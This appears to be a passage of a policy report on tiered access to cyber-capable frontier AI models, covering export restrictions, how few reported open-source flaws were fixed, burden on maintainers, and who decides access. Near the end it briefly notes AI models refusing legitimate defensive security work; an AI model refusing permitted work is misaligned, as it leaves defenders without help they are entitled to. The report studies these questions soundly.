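The June export order cut off American users of Fable 5 as well as foreign ones, but the US government considered only the foreign customers a reason to switch it off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown showed allied users could lose a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at a G7 summit that month but did not discuss the order.

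RUSI expects such restrictions to strengthen the case for "AI sovereignty", in which a country builds or controls its own models. A British group that includes BAE Systems had just announced plans for such a model. Other countries may rely more on open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and RUSI warns that American restrictions could help China gain influence in this way.

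If foreign customers do switch to downloaded models, Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring will no longer cover them.

### How many flaws defenders have fixed

The main argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic wrote in August that Project Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Whether this worked depends on how many flaws defenders fixed in that time.

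By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects. To its knowledge, the projects had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%, according to dashboard figures reproduced by Openwall (2026).

The total grew much faster than the number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out the position on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
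|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic counts | 37,966 |
| Findings in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, a smaller share than in May. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in some tests. The head start apparently ended before maintainers had fixed most of the open-source flaws in the ledger.

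The ledger probably misses some fixes, though. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck, a security company, found 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger recorded only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At that recorded rate, fixing the other 4,866 flaws would take almost 49 years.

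The ledger also leaves out most of what Glasswing's commercial partners do. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly fix. If the partners fixed most of the flaws they found, Glasswing has done far more good than the published numbers suggest, but outsiders can't check. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to having to take the company's word. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but publishing the number its partners have fixed wouldn't help attackers.

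VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because owners would have repaired their systems before attackers could exploit the flaws.

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a comparable ledger for Daybreak, so its defensive results are even harder to judge.

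### The burden on maintainers

There are now too few people to review and fix possible software flaws. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 it had on record. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Many of the reports are also wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still needed assessment. This result is far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic claims for its findings overall, but the sample is small and comes from one heavily tested project.

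Glasswing accounts for only part of the surge in security reports. In *The next circle of security hell*, a developer's account of maintaining software packages, Górny (2026) complains that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". Once a flaw has a public entry and a high severity score, users can also pressure the maintainer over it, even if it hardly matters.

### Remedies so far

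Both companies have offered help to smaller defenders. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in April, and the first recipients included security firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations and in August announced another $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for an AI model to find flaws and draft patches, but they can't pay for a volunteer to take time off work to review the drafts. Dollar for dollar, the $4 million in donations may therefore do more to relieve the main shortage, which is reviewers' time.

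In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort the results themselves. This gives maintainers control over when the reports arrive and moves the work of checking them from Anthropic to the maintainers.

Partner programmes help organisations that would never qualify for a higher tier. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos into products they already sell, and OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike do the same with its models. A hospital can receive a suggested patch without applying for access, though it has to buy the product.

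The companies have also expanded access in the lower tiers. Since October, individuals with Defense Access have been able to use Mythos, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Daybreak Blue users on its Astra models. Both changes help mainly with defensive work.

### Who should decide

Critics of selective access say it favours large firms. When OpenAI named 17 organisations in its programme in April, eight were banks or investment companies and most of the others were technology or security firms. None was a hospital or a water company. One argument for starting with large firms is that a repair to Cisco's equipment protects everyone who uses it. But these firms also gain a commercial advantage. Axios asked in June whether they would build products that competitors without access couldn't match.

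Government involvement can add to that advantage. Writing from India, Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that official help in choosing "trusted partners" makes participation in the US review a competitive asset. A foreign security company could then lose business because of a decision by officials who owe it no explanation.

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse". It wants companies and governments to agree on what each level of access means and publish what qualifies someone as trusted. Formal standards would take years, so it proposes starting with minimum disclosure rules.

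Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by publishing what evidence each cyber tier requires, but it has not addressed the lack of recourse for rejected applicants. A full court-style appeal for every rejected bug bounty hunter would be slow and expensive, but either company could have a different employee reconsider disputed cases and publish how often that changes the result. Those figures would also give outsiders their first measure of how many legitimate users the checks exclude.
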